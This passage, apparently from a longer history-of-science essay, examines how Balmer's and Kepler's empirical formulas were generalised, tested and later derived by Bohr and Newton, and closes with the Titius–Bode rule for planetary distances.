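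With B unchanged, the formula gives a first line for n = 3 (where m = 4) at 3,645.6 × 16/7, or about 8,333 Å, just beyond the red end of the visible range, and a second at 5,696 Å, within it. The German physicist Friedrich Paschen found the first line in 1908, at 18,751 Å. Balmer knew that nobody had found any lines for n = 3 or above, and supposed that they needed quite different temperatures and pressures.

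The remedy is to take the reciprocal of Balmer's original formula before generalising it. His formula for n = 2 is equivalent to

1/λ = R·(1/2² − 1/m²), where R = 4/B.

Replacing the 2 with n gives 1/λ = R·(1/n² − 1/m²). This agrees with Balmer's general formula when n = 2, but for any other n its wavelengths are n²/4 times his. The table compares the two for the first line of each series.

| n | m | Balmer's general formula (Å) | Reciprocal formula (Å) | Measured (Å) |
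|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4,861 | 1,215 | 1,216 |
| 2 | 3 | 6,562 | 6,562 | 6,562 |
| 3 | 4 | 8,333 | 18,749 | 18,751 |
| 4 | 5 | 10,127 | 40,507 | 40,500 ± 300 |

No measurement of the n = 2 series, however precise, could have shown which generalisation was right, because the two formulas are identical there.

Popular accounts often credit Balmer with successfully predicting hydrogen's other series. MacTutor's *Johann Jakob Balmer* states that his suggestion about other values of n "turned out to be correct". *Theodore Lyman, Pioneer of Ultraviolet Vacuum Spectroscopy* (Horowitz, 2024) identifies Balmer's lines for n above 2 with the infrared series that Paschen and others later found. It wrongly adds that Balmer did not mention n = 1, for which he listed the first four fractions. Balmer deserves credit for guessing that hydrogen has a series for each whole number, but he got the wavelengths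 of the other series wrong.

### Rydberg's shared constant

Hartley had already found a good reason to work with reciprocals of wavelength. He listed the lines of several metals by the number of waves per millimetre and found that zinc has three groups of three lines with nearly the same spacing: 2,079, 2,118 and 2,136; 2,989, 3,028 and 3,046; and 3,571, 3,609 and 3,629. The gap between the first two lines is 39 waves per millimetre in the first two groups and 38 in the third. In wavelengths, the same gap shrinks from 89 Å in the first group to 29 Å in the third, which makes the pattern hard to see.

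Johannes Rydberg, a physicist at Lund in Sweden, found the same regularity independently and went much further. Rydberg (1890), in *On the Structure of the Line-Spectra of the Chemical Elements*, sorted the lines of many elements into series and described each series with the formula

ν = L − R/(m + μ)²

where ν is the wave number, the number of waves in a centimetre. L is the limit that the lines approach as m grows, and μ is a number that shifts all the m's by the same amount. For hydrogen's visible series, μ = 0 and L = R/4, which is Balmer's formula again.

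Rydberg fitted L and μ to each series, but he used the same R, 109,721.6 waves per centimetre, for all series and all elements. R, the Rydberg constant, equals 4 divided by 3,645.589 Å, the value of B that Balmer listed for Ångström's four lines, so Rydberg seems to have taken it from hydrogen. He had studied only the first three groups of the periodic table, but saw no reason to doubt that the other elements would behave the same way.

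The formula was less exact for other elements than for hydrogen. Rydberg gave nine lithium lines as an example, with L = 43,487.7 and μ = 0.9596. Eight of the residuals are under 1 Å, but the other is 2.2 Å, about 1 part in 1,500 of the wavelength.

The series of a single element are also related to one another. Rydberg distinguished a "principal" series, which contains the strongest lines of metals such as sodium, from "sharp" and "diffuse" series. He found that the sharp and diffuse series have the same limit, and that one equation covers both the principal and the sharp series:

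ν = R/(m₁ + μ₁)² − R/(m₂ + μ₂)²

Holding m₁ at 1 and increasing m₂ gives the principal series. Holding m₂ at 1 and increasing m₁ gives the sharp series, apart from the sign. Because of these connections, Rydberg needed only three constants besides R for the whole spectrum of lithium, and four for each of the other alkali metals.

Rydberg also noticed that the constants change regularly from one element to the next in the periodic table. Chemists had measured only two gallium lines. Without using them, he estimated gallium's constants from those of its neighbours and calculated wavelengths of about 4,174 and 4,034 Å. One pair of observers had measured 4,171 and 4,033 Å, and another observer 4,170 and 4,031 Å. Balmer had to fit his formula to hydrogen before it could predict anything, whereas Rydberg predicted gallium's lines without taking any constants from gallium.

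### Kayser and Runge's closer fit

In the same year the German physicists Heinrich Kayser and Carl Runge published a rival formula:

ν = a − b/m² − c/m⁴

It also reduces to Balmer's formula when c = 0. Kayser and Runge fitted all three constants separately for each series, so they needed nine constants for lithium's three series, while Rydberg needed three plus the shared R.

For lithium's principal series, they had a = 43,585, b = 133,670 and c = 1,100,084, with m = 3 for the first line. The table compares the wavelengths from both formulas with modern values.

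| Line of lithium | Rydberg (Å) | Kayser and Runge (Å) | Modern value (Å) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,704.8 | 6,600.1 | 6,707.8 |
| 2 | 3,229.8 | 3,232.8 | 3,232.7 |
| 3 | 2,740.5 | 2,741.4 | 2,741.2 |
| 4 | 2,562.3 | 2,562.6 | 2,562.3 |
| 5 | 2,475.3 | 2,475.3 | 2,475.1 |

Kayser and Runge's formula is much better than Rydberg's for the second and third lines. It stays within about 0.3 Å for four lines in a row, while Rydberg's misses the second by almost 3 Å. But Kayser and Runge's is wrong by more than 100 Å for the first line, the strong red one. Schuster remarked in 1896 that their formula was only approximate and failed at m = 3. It is also worse than Rydberg's at the other end of the series. The modern value of the series limit, converted to the same scale, is about 43,500. Rydberg's value was 12 too low, and Kayser and Runge's was 85 too high.

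So Kayser and Runge's formula, which had more constants, fitted better over the middle of the series, and Rydberg's was more accurate outside it. Kayser and Runge's formula also obscured what hydrogen and lithium have in common. Rydberg could use one R for both, whereas their b is 109,722 for hydrogen and 133,670 for lithium. Anyone who compared the formulas only on the lines that both fitted reasonably well would probably have preferred Kayser and Runge's.

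The Swiss physicist Walter Ritz later improved Rydberg's fit by adding to m + μ a small correction proportional to the line's distance from the limit of its series. Each series then had three constants, as in Kayser and Runge's formula, but R remained universal.

### Ritz's combination principle

Schuster made the first sound prediction of an infrared hydrogen series in 1896. He had noticed that subtracting the wave number of the first principal line from the limit of the principal series gives the limit of the other two series. This law had already been noticed, since it follows from Rydberg's equation of 1890, but Schuster was astonished that something so simple had, as he thought, been missed for so long. In Rydberg's equation, the limit of the principal series is R/(1 + μ₁)², and subtracting the first line leaves R/(1 + μ₂)², the limit of the sharp series. Schuster then applied the law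 to hydrogen and predicted "with some confidence" infrared lines crowding towards 8,206.6 Å. This is within a few ångströms of the limit of the series that Paschen began to find in 1908.

Ritz (1908), in *On a New Law of Series Spectra*, turned Rydberg's two-term equation into a general method, the combination principle. Every line's wave number is the difference between two terms, so combining terms from known series gives the wave numbers of new lines without any new constants. In helium, one such combination gives a line at 26,244.78 waves per centimetre, within 0.08 of the observed value.

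Applied to hydrogen, the principle gives the position of an infrared line from two visible ones by subtraction alone. The wave number of Hβ is R·(1/2² − 1/4²) and that of Hα is R·(1/2² − 1/3²). Subtracting the second from the first cancels the 1/2² and leaves R·(1/3² − 1/4²), the first line of the series for n = 3. Ångström's wavelengths give wave numbers of 20,573 cm⁻¹ for Hβ and 15,239 cm⁻¹ for Hα. The difference is 5,334 cm⁻¹, which corresponds to a wavelength of about 18,748 Å, almost three times that of Hα.

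Paschen tested this the same year. He explained in *Zur Kenntnis ultraroter Linienspektra. I* (1908), a paper on infrared spectra, that he had set out only to provide accurate reference wavelengths. He then found a helium line that belonged to no known series and attributed it to an impurity, until Ritz told him that the combination principle allowed a helium line at exactly that wavelength. At Ritz's suggestion, Paschen then looked for the hydrogen series.

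Paschen failed many times to detect the line when he viewed a glowing tube from the side. When he viewed a tube from its end, so that the light came through a greater depth of gas, the line appeared at once, at 18,751 Å. He also found the next line at 12,818 Å, close to the 12,817 Å given by the reciprocal formula. Brackett (1922), in *Visible and Infra-Red Radiation of Hydrogen*, writes that these lines were so faint that Paschen had to set his instrument to Ritz's predicted wavelength to detect them.

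The discovery of the Paschen lines is stronger evidence for the formula than Balmer's fifth line. Nobody had seen the Paschen lines before, they lay far outside the range of the original data, and Balmer's own generalisation predicted different wavelengths for them. Their discovery was also the formula's last major success before Bohr derived it in 1913.

However, the principle gives the wavelengths of possible lines but does not predict which of them will appear. Ritz reported a combination that observers had found in helium, potassium and rubidium but not in sodium or lithium. Norton explains that quantum theory later supplied "selection rules" that exclude the missing lines.

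### The ultraviolet lines and Ritz's magnetic atom

The series for n = 1 took longer to identify, although its first line was already on record. The series lies in the far ultraviolet, which air absorbs, so the American physicist Theodore Lyman had to enclose his apparatus. In *The Spectrum of Hydrogen in the Region of Extremely Short Wave-Length* (Lyman, 1906), he described filling it with hydrogen and using no window between the glowing gas and the spectroscope, because even the clearest fluorite blocked the shortest wavelengths. By 1904 he had listed more than 130 lines. One was at 1,215.6 Å, but Lyman had no formula that would have drawn his attention to it, and he did not claim that all the lines came from hydrogen.

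Ten years later, Lyman announced hydrogen lines near 1,216 and 1,026 Å, and soon added one near 972 Å. The reciprocal formula gives 1,215, 1,025 and 972 Å. According to Horowitz, Ritz's prediction led Lyman to pick these lines out of his long lists.

A match with one line on such a list is weak evidence. Lyman's 1906 paper listed 362 lines over about 800 Å, so a wavelength chosen at random would fall within half an ångström of some line about a third of the time. The case for the series rests on three lines being in the right places, the first of which is prominent in hydrogen's spectrum.

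Frederick Brackett added two lines of the series for n = 4 in 1922, at 4.05 and 2.63 thousandths of a millimetre, and August Pfund found the first line for n = 5 in 1924. All three lines agree with the reciprocal formula. By then, however, physicists could use Bohr's theory to predict where to look, and Bohr had reassigned to helium two other series once attributed to hydrogen.

Ritz had also tried to explain the formula. He imagined an electron vibrating in the magnetic field of tiny identical magnets joined end to end inside the atom, and showed that such a system could produce Balmer's frequencies. Each term in a line's wave number represented the influence of one magnetic pole. *Walter Ritz as a theoretical physicist* also describes his earlier model, which relied on elastic vibrations. Both models were classical, and both were wrong, but Ritz's combination principle did not depend on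 either. He died in 1909, four years before Bohr derived the formula from a different model of the atom.

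## How Newton and Bohr derived the formulas and corrected them

Newton and Bohr each knew the formula they wanted to derive and relied on it while building their theories, so it was unsurprising that the theories reproduced it. Their derivations became convincing because the same assumptions also gave results that neither man had put in, such as the value of a constant or the size of a small error in the original formula.

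### The third law from an inverse-square force

Suppose that a planet moves at a steady speed on a circle of radius a around the Sun, and that the Sun's gravity is the only force on it. The third law then follows in four steps:

1. The planet covers the circumference, 2πa, in one period T, so its speed is v = 2πa/T.
2. A body moving on a circle accelerates towards the centre at v²/a, which here equals 4π²a/T².
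3. Under Newton's law of gravitation, the Sun accelerates the planet by GS/a², where S is the Sun's mass and G is a constant of nature.
4. Steps 2 and 3 describe the same acceleration, so 4π²a/T² = GS/a². Rearranging gives a³/T² = GS/4π².

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the planet, so a³/T² has the same value for every planet. That value is 1 when T is in years and a is in astronomical units. Newton proved that the result also holds for ellipses if a is the semi-major axis.

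Kepler had found the exponent 3/2 by searching, but here it follows from how gravity weakens with distance. If gravity weakened as 1/a, a planet's period would be proportional to its distance, and if it weakened as 1/a³, the period would grow as a². Newton also inferred the force from the third law. The exponent of 1.502 that Kepler's figures give for Mercury and Saturn corresponds to a force that weakens as 1/a^2.004.

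The orientation of the orbits was further evidence that gravity weakens as 1/a^2. Newton worked out how a slightly different force would affect an almost circular ellipse. If gravity weakened as 1/a^2.01, the ellipse's long diameter would turn by about 1.8 degrees on every orbit. The planets' ellipses turn by less than a degree in a century.

Both clues come from the planets' motions, but the Moon allowed a test that also used objects falling on Earth. For bodies orbiting the Earth, the formula uses the Earth's mass instead of the Sun's. G times the Earth's mass equals the acceleration of a falling stone multiplied by the square of the Earth's radius. With modern values of 9.81 metres per second per second for the acceleration, 6,371 km for the radius and 384,400 km for the Moon's distance, the formula gives the Moon a period of 27.5 days, compared with the actual 27.3 days. Newton made an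 equivalent comparison in the *Principia*, where he calculated that if the Moon stopped in its orbit, it would fall as far in the first minute as a stone near the ground falls in the first second.

Newton's theory also settled the dispute over the area law, which many astronomers had replaced with rules based on the equant. He proved that a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times if and only if the force on it always points towards the Sun. The equant rules would need a force that also pushes the planet sideways, so they were approximations to the area law.

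### The correction for the planet's mass

The four steps treat the Sun as fixed, but the planet also pulls on the Sun, and both move around their common centre of mass. Let P be the planet's mass and a the distance between the two bodies. The planet's circle around the common centre then has a radius of aS/(S + P), slightly less than a. Step 2 becomes (4π²/T²)·aS/(S + P), while the acceleration in step 3 is still GS/a². Setting them equal and cancelling S gives

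a³/T² = G(S + P)/4π²

In the corrected formula, the sum of the Sun's and the planet's masses replaces the Sun's mass alone, so a³/T² varies slightly between planets. The correction is largest for Jupiter. Its mass is about 1/1,047 of the Sun's, so its a³/T² is 0.096 per cent larger than that of a planet with negligible mass. At Jupiter's distance, this shortens the period of almost twelve years by about two days. The correction shortens the Earth's year by less than a minute.

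Kepler could not have noticed this, because the errors in his distances hid it. In his figures, Jupiter's a³ is about 0.1 per cent smaller than its T². Modern values of 5.203 AU and 11.862 years make it about 0.1 per cent larger, as the corrected formula requires.

The formula also explains why Jupiter's moons follow the third law with a different constant. For them, S is Jupiter's mass and P is the moon's mass. Callisto orbits at 0.012585 AU with a period of 0.045692 years, so its a³/T² is 0.000955, or 1/1,047. Astronomers can calculate Jupiter's mass this way. The moons are so light that their masses change the constant by less than one part in 10,000, so all four appear to share it.

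The Moon is unusually heavy for a moon, at 1/81 of the Earth's mass. Including its mass in the formula shortens the calculated period from 27.5 days to 27.3 and removes most of the error.

The two-body formula still leaves out the other planets. When Saturn and Jupiter are closest, Jupiter's pull on Saturn is about 0.5 per cent of the Sun's. Kepler had suspected that the planets disturb one another, and Newton's theory gave the force, but working out its long-term effects was very difficult. In 1785 Pierre-Simon Laplace finally showed that the slow changes in the two planets' motions come from their mutual attraction, whose effects build up because five of Jupiter's orbits take almost as long as two of Saturn's.

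### Whether Newton contradicted Kepler

Newton could infer the inverse-square force from Kepler's laws even if they were only approximately true, because a small error in the exponent of the third law produces only a small error in the exponent of the force law. In the third edition of the *Principia* (1726), he gave the rule that propositions inferred from observations should count as exactly or very nearly true until other observations refine them or reveal exceptions.

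The French physicist Pierre Duhem objected in 1906 to Newton's claim to have drawn his law of gravitation from observation. Duhem described the Newtonian method as requiring every principle of a theory to come from observation by induction and generalisation, or to follow mathematically from principles that do (quoted in Aguilar Sandoval, 2025, *Pierre Duhem on Induction and Inference in Scientific Discovery*). He argued that the law of gravitation could not have come from Kepler's laws in this way. If every body attracts every other, the planets pull one another off their ellipses, so Kepler's laws are false. A theory that contradicts Kepler's laws can be neither a consequence nor a generalisation of them. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, Duhem held that the only test of a physical theory is to compare its consequences with the experimental laws it has to represent.

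Karl Popper made a similar argument in 1957. He pointed out that the third law fails even if each planet is alone with the Sun, because a³/T² depends on the combined mass of the Sun and the planet. To get Kepler's version exactly, one has to assume that all planets have the same mass or that they have none, and both assumptions are false. Kepler's laws also contain no hint of the correction, since mass doesn't appear in them. Popper concluded that neither deduction nor induction leads from Kepler's laws to Newton's theory.

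Kepler's laws can be evidence for Newton's theory, even though Duhem and Popper were right that nobody can deduce the theory from them. Tycho's observations showed only that the orbits are ellipses to within a few arcminutes, and this remains true if Newton is right. Norton notes that the ellipses support the inverse-square law, which then leads to corrections to the ellipses.

Vindicating Kepler's laws requires arguing in the other direction, from Newton's theory to the laws. Newton's theory contradicts the exact third law, as it does Galileo's law of falling bodies, so nobody can deduce that law from it. But the theory and the planets' masses do imply that, apart from the small disturbances between planets, a³/T² is the same for all of them to within a tenth of a per cent, and it is fair to call that result "derived". The corrected formula also meets Schaffner's requirement that a derivation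 explain why the old law was wrong and why it worked so well. The law was wrong because planets have mass, and it worked because the Sun is over a thousand times as massive as any of them. If Jupiter had a tenth of the Sun's mass, its a³/T² would be 10 per cent too large, and Kepler would probably not have found a single law for all six planets.

### Balmer's formula from Bohr's atom

Balmer's formula had no accepted theory behind it for 28 years. In 1911 Ernest Rutherford proposed that an atom consists of a small, heavy, positively charged nucleus surrounded by electrons. A hydrogen atom would then resemble a Sun with one planet, held together by an electrical attraction that, like gravity, weakens with the square of the distance. But under the physics of the time, a circling electron should radiate away its energy and spiral into the nucleus.

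Bohr (1913), in *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*, assumed that the electron has certain "stationary" orbits in which it obeys ordinary mechanics but emits no light. It emits light only when it passes from one of these orbits to another. The light's frequency ν is the energy the electron loses divided by Planck's constant h, which Max Planck had introduced in his theory of heat radiation. In Bohr's model, a circular orbit is allowed only if the electron's angular momentum (its mass times its speed times the orbit's radius) is a whole number n times h/2π.

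The derivation below is close to the physicist Volker Thomsen's modern version. The electron has mass mₑ, charge e, speed v and orbital radius r, in units where the electrical attraction is e²/r².

1. The attraction keeps the electron on its circle, so mₑv²/r = e²/r².
2. The rule for allowed orbits is mₑvr = nh/2π.
3. Eliminating v gives the allowed radii, r = n²h²/(4π²mₑe²).
4. The electron's kinetic energy is e²/2r and its potential energy is −e²/r. They add up to −e²/2r, which equals −2π²mₑe⁴/(h²n²).
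5. When the electron falls from orbit m to orbit n, it loses (2π²mₑe⁴/h²)·(1/n² − 1/m²). Dividing by h gives the frequency of the light, and dividing by the speed of light c gives 1/λ = R·(1/n² − 1/m²), with R = 2π²mₑe⁴/(h³c).

For n = 2, Bohr's formula is the same as Balmer's, and for n = 3 it gives the infrared series that Paschen had found. Bohr also expected series for n = 1 and for n above 3, which nobody had yet identified. In Bohr's atom, the radius of the orbit grows as n² and the electron's period as n³, so the square of the period is proportional to the cube of the radius, as in Kepler's third law.

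Physicists had obtained values for e, mₑ and h from experiments unrelated to hydrogen's spectrum. From those values, Bohr calculated that the number multiplying the bracket in the formula for frequency should be 3.1 × 10¹⁵ per second. The value measured from the spectrum was 3.290 × 10¹⁵, about 6 per cent more. This was a reasonable match, because the calculation magnifies errors in the constants. Experimenters had measured the ratio e/mₑ rather than mₑ, so the result depends on the fifth power of e and the third power of h, and an error of 1 per cent in e alone changes it by about 5 per cent. With modern values of the constants, the same expression gives 3.290 × 10¹⁵.

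Bohr's rule for the allowed orbits was less independent of Balmer's formula. Norton quotes Bohr's later remark that everything became clear to him as soon as he saw the formula. In the 1913 paper, Bohr showed that the rule could have taken a more general form, with an unknown function of n. He made the function proportional to n because only that choice gave a formula of Balmer's shape.

This still left a factor to determine, and Bohr found it by considering very large orbits. He argued that the light's frequency there should agree with ordinary physics, in which it equals the number of revolutions the electron makes per second. If K is the 3.290 × 10¹⁵ in the formula, his final rule gives 2K/n³ revolutions per second in orbit n. When the electron falls from the second orbit to the first, the light's frequency is 0.75K, while the orbital frequencies are 0.25K in the second orbit and 2K in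 the first. When it falls from orbit 100 to orbit 99, the light's frequency is 2.030 × 10⁻⁶ K, between the orbital frequencies of 2.000 × 10⁻⁶ K and 2.061 × 10⁻⁶ K. Any other factor would have broken this agreement, so Bohr could derive the formula's constant from his theory, having taken its form from Balmer.

The theory also explains why Rydberg could use one constant for many elements. In a neutral atom, the nucleus and inner electrons together act on an electron far outside them like one unit of positive charge, just as in hydrogen. Closer in, the inner electrons matter more, and the simple formula no longer holds. Ritz's combination principle also follows, because an electron loses the same total energy whether it falls from one orbit to another directly or by way of an orbit in between. The frequencies of the two shorter jumps therefore add up to that of the longer one.

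A theory of the atom could match measurements well and still be wrong. John William Nicholson had recently used rings of electrons and Planck's constant to account for unidentified lines from nebulae and the Sun's outer atmosphere. Bohr called the agreement excellent, but objected that the theory could not account for Balmer's and Rydberg's formulas. Nicholson's theory also required elements that nobody had found on Earth. The lines turned out to come from familiar elements, such as oxygen and iron, that had lost some of their electrons.

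### The helium test

Lines that most spectroscopists attributed to hydrogen were a harder test of Bohr's theory. In the 1890s, Williamina Fleming at the Harvard College Observatory found unusual lines in photographs of the spectrum of the star ζ Puppis. McEachern and Friedrich (2024), in *The Spectrum of He+ as a Proving Ground for Bohr's Model*, trace the discovery to her, although the lines are named after the observatory's director, Edward Pickering, who announced them in 1896 and credited her.

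The Pickering lines fit Balmer's formula if m takes half-integer values such as 2.5 and 3.5. In 1912 the British spectroscopist Alfred Fowler produced several of these lines, and others that fit R·(1/1.5² − 1/m²), in a tube containing hydrogen and helium. He attributed them all to hydrogen.

Bohr multiplied the top and bottom of each term by 4, which turned the halves into whole numbers. Fowler's series became 4R·(1/3² − 1/m²) and Pickering's became 4R·(1/4² − 1/m²). In Bohr's theory, a single electron circling a nucleus with twice hydrogen's charge produces these series, because doubling the charge makes the energies four times as large. Helium has such a nucleus, so the lines would come from helium atoms that have lost one of their two electrons.

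The two formulas give the same wavelengths, so the match did not show which element the lines came from. *Early Atomic Models* (2012) finds it inexplicable that Fowler ruled out helium, given that he could not produce the lines with hydrogen alone. But nobody had produced them with helium alone either, as AIP's *The spectrum of He+ as a proving ground for Bohr's model* points out. Bohr suggested that hydrogen might help strip electrons from the helium atoms. Evan Evans, who worked in Rutherford's laboratory, then obtained the lines from helium so pure that he saw no trace of hydrogen's ordinary lines.

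Fowler remained unconvinced because the theory required the constant for the helium lines to be exactly four times the constant for hydrogen, and the measured ratio was 4.0016. The difference is only 0.04 per cent, but it shifts the strong helium line near 4,686 Å by almost 2 Å, about twenty times Balmer's largest residual for the visible hydrogen lines.

Bohr replied that he had treated the nucleus as fixed. In reality the electron and the nucleus circle their common centre of mass, just as a planet and the Sun do. To allow for this, he replaced the electron's mass in the formula for R with

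mₑM/(mₑ + M)

where M is the mass of the nucleus. This lowers hydrogen's constant by about 0.054 per cent and helium's by only 0.014 per cent, because a helium nucleus is about four times as heavy. The ratio of the two constants becomes

4·(1 + mₑ/M_H)/(1 + mₑ/M_He) = 4.00163

where M_H and M_He are the masses of the two nuclei. The table shows the effect on four of the lines, calculated from hydrogen's constant. The first line belongs to Fowler's series and the other three to Pickering's.

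| Jump (from m to n) | With a ratio of exactly 4 (Å) | With a ratio of 4.00163 (Å) | Modern value (Å) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 3 | 4,687.8 | 4,685.8 | 4,685.7 |
| 7 to 4 | 5,413.8 | 5,411.6 | 5,411.5 |
| 9 to 4 | 4,543.5 | 4,541.7 | 4,541.6 |
| 11 to 4 | 4,201.6 | 4,199.9 | 4,199.8 |

The correction removes almost all of the discrepancy. Pickering's own measurements could not have tested the correction. According to AIP, his two sets of 1897 wavelengths give ratios of 4.00101 and 4.00011.

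In *The isotope effect*, Kragh (2011) mentions that the philosopher Imre Lakatos later called Bohr's reassignment of the lines to helium a "monster-adjustment", meaning that Bohr had reinterpreted an apparent counterexample as support. Bohr's mass correction came after the ratio had been measured, but he could not adjust his theory to fit it because the correction introduced no free constant and the masses were already known. He made the correction only after Fowler objected, which could make it look like a similar rescue, but he had written in his first paper that he was neglecting the electron's mass relative to that of the nucleus for simplicity.

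Fowler accepted the result. In 1914 he used Bohr's correction in reverse to calculate from the spectra that a hydrogen nucleus is 1,836 ± 12 times as heavy as an electron (Kragh 2013, *The many faces of the Bohr atom*). The modern figure is 1,836.2. When Albert Einstein heard about the helium lines in 1913, he concluded that the frequency of the light does not depend on how often the electron circles the nucleus, and that Bohr's theory must be right.

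The mass correction also separates lines that had seemed identical. If the ratio were exactly 4, every second Pickering line would coincide with a Balmer line. Physics Forums' *Understanding Bohr's Helium Lines*, quoting the astronomer Plaskett, explains that with the correction they only nearly coincide. For example, the helium line next to Hα should lie about 2.7 Å to its violet side.

Bohr (1915), in *On the Quantum Theory of Radiation and the Structure of the Atom*, added evidence that did not depend on wavelengths. The physicist Rau had found that producing the Balmer lines took at least about 13 volts, and producing the disputed lines took at least about 80. Bohr had calculated 13.6 volts for removing hydrogen's electron and 81.3 for removing both of helium's. The agreement supported assigning the disputed lines to helium, although Bohr's figure for helium relied on a model of the neutral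 atom that later failed.

### What survived of Bohr's theory

Einstein's verdict was too strong, because Bohr's orbits worked well only for atoms with a single electron. For neutral helium, Bohr calculated that removing the first electron takes 29.3 volts, and Rau's rough measurement of nearly 30 seemed to confirm it, but the modern value is 24.6. Bohr first arranged the electrons of heavier atoms in flat rings, and in the early 1920s he replaced the rings with interlocking ellipses. Kragh describes a series of different models that shared only a few basic assumptions. According to McEachern and Friedrich, Bohr's contemporaries regarded his model as ad hoc, and it remained tentative until quantum mechanics arrived in 1925–26.

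Quantum mechanics replaced Bohr's orbits with a description in which an electron in an atom has no definite path. In hydrogen's lowest state, the electron's orbital angular momentum is zero, whereas Bohr's model gave it a value of h/2π. But the simplest quantum-mechanical treatment of hydrogen gives exactly the energies in step 4 of Bohr's derivation, and therefore the same formula for the spectral lines, including the correction for the mass of the nucleus.

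Balmer's formula is still only an approximation, because it gives one wavelength for Hα, which is a group of lines very close together. The two strongest are about 0.14 Å apart. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld added elliptical orbits and relativity to Bohr's theory and found that each energy level splits into several closely spaced levels, which produce this "fine structure". Quantum mechanics later explained the splitting without orbits, through relativity and the electron's spin, a built-in angular momentum.

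Bohr therefore derived a nearly correct formula from partly false assumptions, so 1926 is a safer date for its vindication than 1913. Newton's theory is also false in places. It doesn't explain 43 arcseconds per century of the turning of Mercury's ellipse, which general relativity accounts for. But Newton's theory remains extremely accurate for the other planets, whereas Bohr's failed on helium, the second-simplest element.

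### Constants, deviations and limits

Before the derivations, the constants in both formulas came only from the data that the formulas described. Bohr's theory fixed the Rydberg constant from measurements of electrons and heat. Newton's theory was less complete in this respect. A falling stone fixes the constant for bodies orbiting the Earth, but astronomers have no comparable way to measure the Sun's mass, so they still get it from the planets' motions. Newton's theory did turn the separate constants for the Sun, Jupiter and the Earth into measures of one quantity, mass.

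Both theories also gave the size of deviations from the original formulas before anyone had observed them. Bohr realised that the lines of two atoms of the same element would differ slightly if their nuclei had different masses. He and the spectroscopist Hans Marius Hansen looked for hydrogen of three times the ordinary mass but did not find it. For hydrogen of twice the ordinary mass, Kragh gives a shift of 2.7 parts in 10,000, or about 1.8 Å for Hα. Harold Urey, George Murphy and Ferdinand Brickwedde discovered this form, deuterium, in 1932 by looking for its shifted lines.

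Physicists could also use the derivations to work out where the formulas stop being useful. For two stars of equal mass, the constant in Kepler's third law is off by a factor of two if it is calculated from the mass of only one star, so astronomers who study double stars have to use the sum of the masses. With three or more bodies of similar mass, the orbits need not be even roughly elliptical.

Bohr could explain why experimenters had seen only 12 Balmer lines in laboratory tubes when astronomers had found 33 in the sky. A hydrogen atom's diameter grows as n², so at n = 33 it is over a thousand times its normal size. An atom that large fits between its neighbours only if the gas is very thin, and a thin gas has to fill a huge volume to give off enough light to see. Kragh reports that in 1965 radio astronomers detected jumps between levels near n = 100, and that they have since found hydrogen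 atoms in states as high as n = 350 in the gas between the stars.

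## The Titius–Bode rule from 1766 to the discovery of Neptune

Kepler's third law and Newton's theory allow a planet to orbit the Sun at any distance, and the third law gives the period for that distance. Kepler had tried to explain the planets' distances with his nested solids, and the Titius–Bode rule was a later attempt to find a pattern in them.

### A paragraph in a translation

The 1715 English edition of David Gregory's astronomy textbook gave the distances of the six known planets from the Sun as about 4, 7, 10, 15, 52 and 95, with the Earth's distance set at 10. The German philosopher Christian Wolff printed similar figures in 1724. Watkins writes in *Relationship for Planets and Satellites and their Order Number* that Gregory's list is apparently the earliest statement of the rule, but the figures are only rounded measurements, and Gregory did not derive them from a doubling sequence.

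Titius, a professor at Wittenberg, introduced the doubling in 1766 in a paragraph he inserted into his translation of a book by the Swiss naturalist Charles Bonnet. He divided Saturn's distance into 100 parts and wrote the planets' distances as 4, 4 + 3, 4 + 6, 4 + 12, 4 + 48 and 4 + 96. This put Mars at 16 and Saturn at 100, whereas their measured distances are about 15 and 95 when Earth's is set to 10. Nobody had seen anything at 4 + 24, between Mars and Jupiter. Titius could not believe that the Creator had left this space empty, and he suggested that it contained undiscovered moons of Mars or Jupiter. Bode repeated the passage in a 1772 textbook, crediting Titius only in later editions, but he expected a planet in the gap.

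In astronomical units, the rule is

d = 0.4 + 0.3·2ⁿ

where n is now the number of doublings: 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars, and so on outwards. The table compares the rule with modern distances. The residual is the rule's value minus the measured one, as a percentage of the measured one.

| Body | Discovered | n | Rule (AU) | Measured (AU) | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | before 1766 | −∞ | 0.4 | 0.387 | +3.4% |
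| Venus | before 1766 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.723 | −3.2% |
| Earth | | 1 | 1.0 | 1.000 | 0 (sets the units) |
| Mars | before 1766 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.524 | +5.0% |
| Ceres | 1801 | 3 | 2.8 | 2.77 | +1.1% |
| Jupiter | before 1766 | 4 | 5.2 | 5.203 | −0.1% |
| Saturn | before 1766 | 5 | 10.0 | 9.54 | +4.8% |
| Uranus | 1781 | 6 | 19.6 | 19.2 | +2.1% |
| Neptune | 1846 | 7 | 38.8 | 30.07 | +29% |
| Pluto | 1930 | 8 | 77.2 | 39.5 | +95% |

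The residuals for Mercury, Venus, Mars and Saturn, including 5 per cent for Mars, were too large to be measurement errors. Kepler's distances had been accurate to better than half a per cent, and astronomers in 1766 could also calculate the planets' relative distances from their periods with the third law. Balmer, by contrast, could attribute his residuals in the ultraviolet to errors in the observations.

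### The choices behind the fit

The rule has three free constants: 0.4, 0.3 and the multiplier 2. Fitting three constants to six planets would leave three planets as checks, but Titius also made two exceptions. *Bode's Law and the Missing Planet* (1972) describes the rule as accurate to a few per cent if one place stays vacant and Mercury gets a special value of n. Without the vacant place, the rule would put Jupiter at 2.8 AU and Saturn at 5.2 AU.

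Titius evidently took the outer planets into account when he chose the constants. Fitting them exactly to the measured distances of Mercury, Venus and the Earth gives a multiplier of 1.82 instead of 2. Mars still fits well, but Jupiter comes out at 4.1 AU and Saturn at 7.2 AU, both more than 20 per cent too close to the Sun.

The naturalist Humboldt, in *Cosmos*, suggested that Titius had worked inwards from Saturn. If Saturn is at 100, subtracting 4 leaves 96, which can be halved five times to give 48, 24, 12, 6 and 3. Titius would then have chosen 4 for Mercury mainly to make Saturn's total a round number. When Humboldt compared the planets with the rule, setting Saturn's distance at exactly 100, Venus was almost 9 per cent farther out than the rule predicted and Jupiter almost 5 per cent. The better fit in the table depends on using the Earth's distance as the unit.

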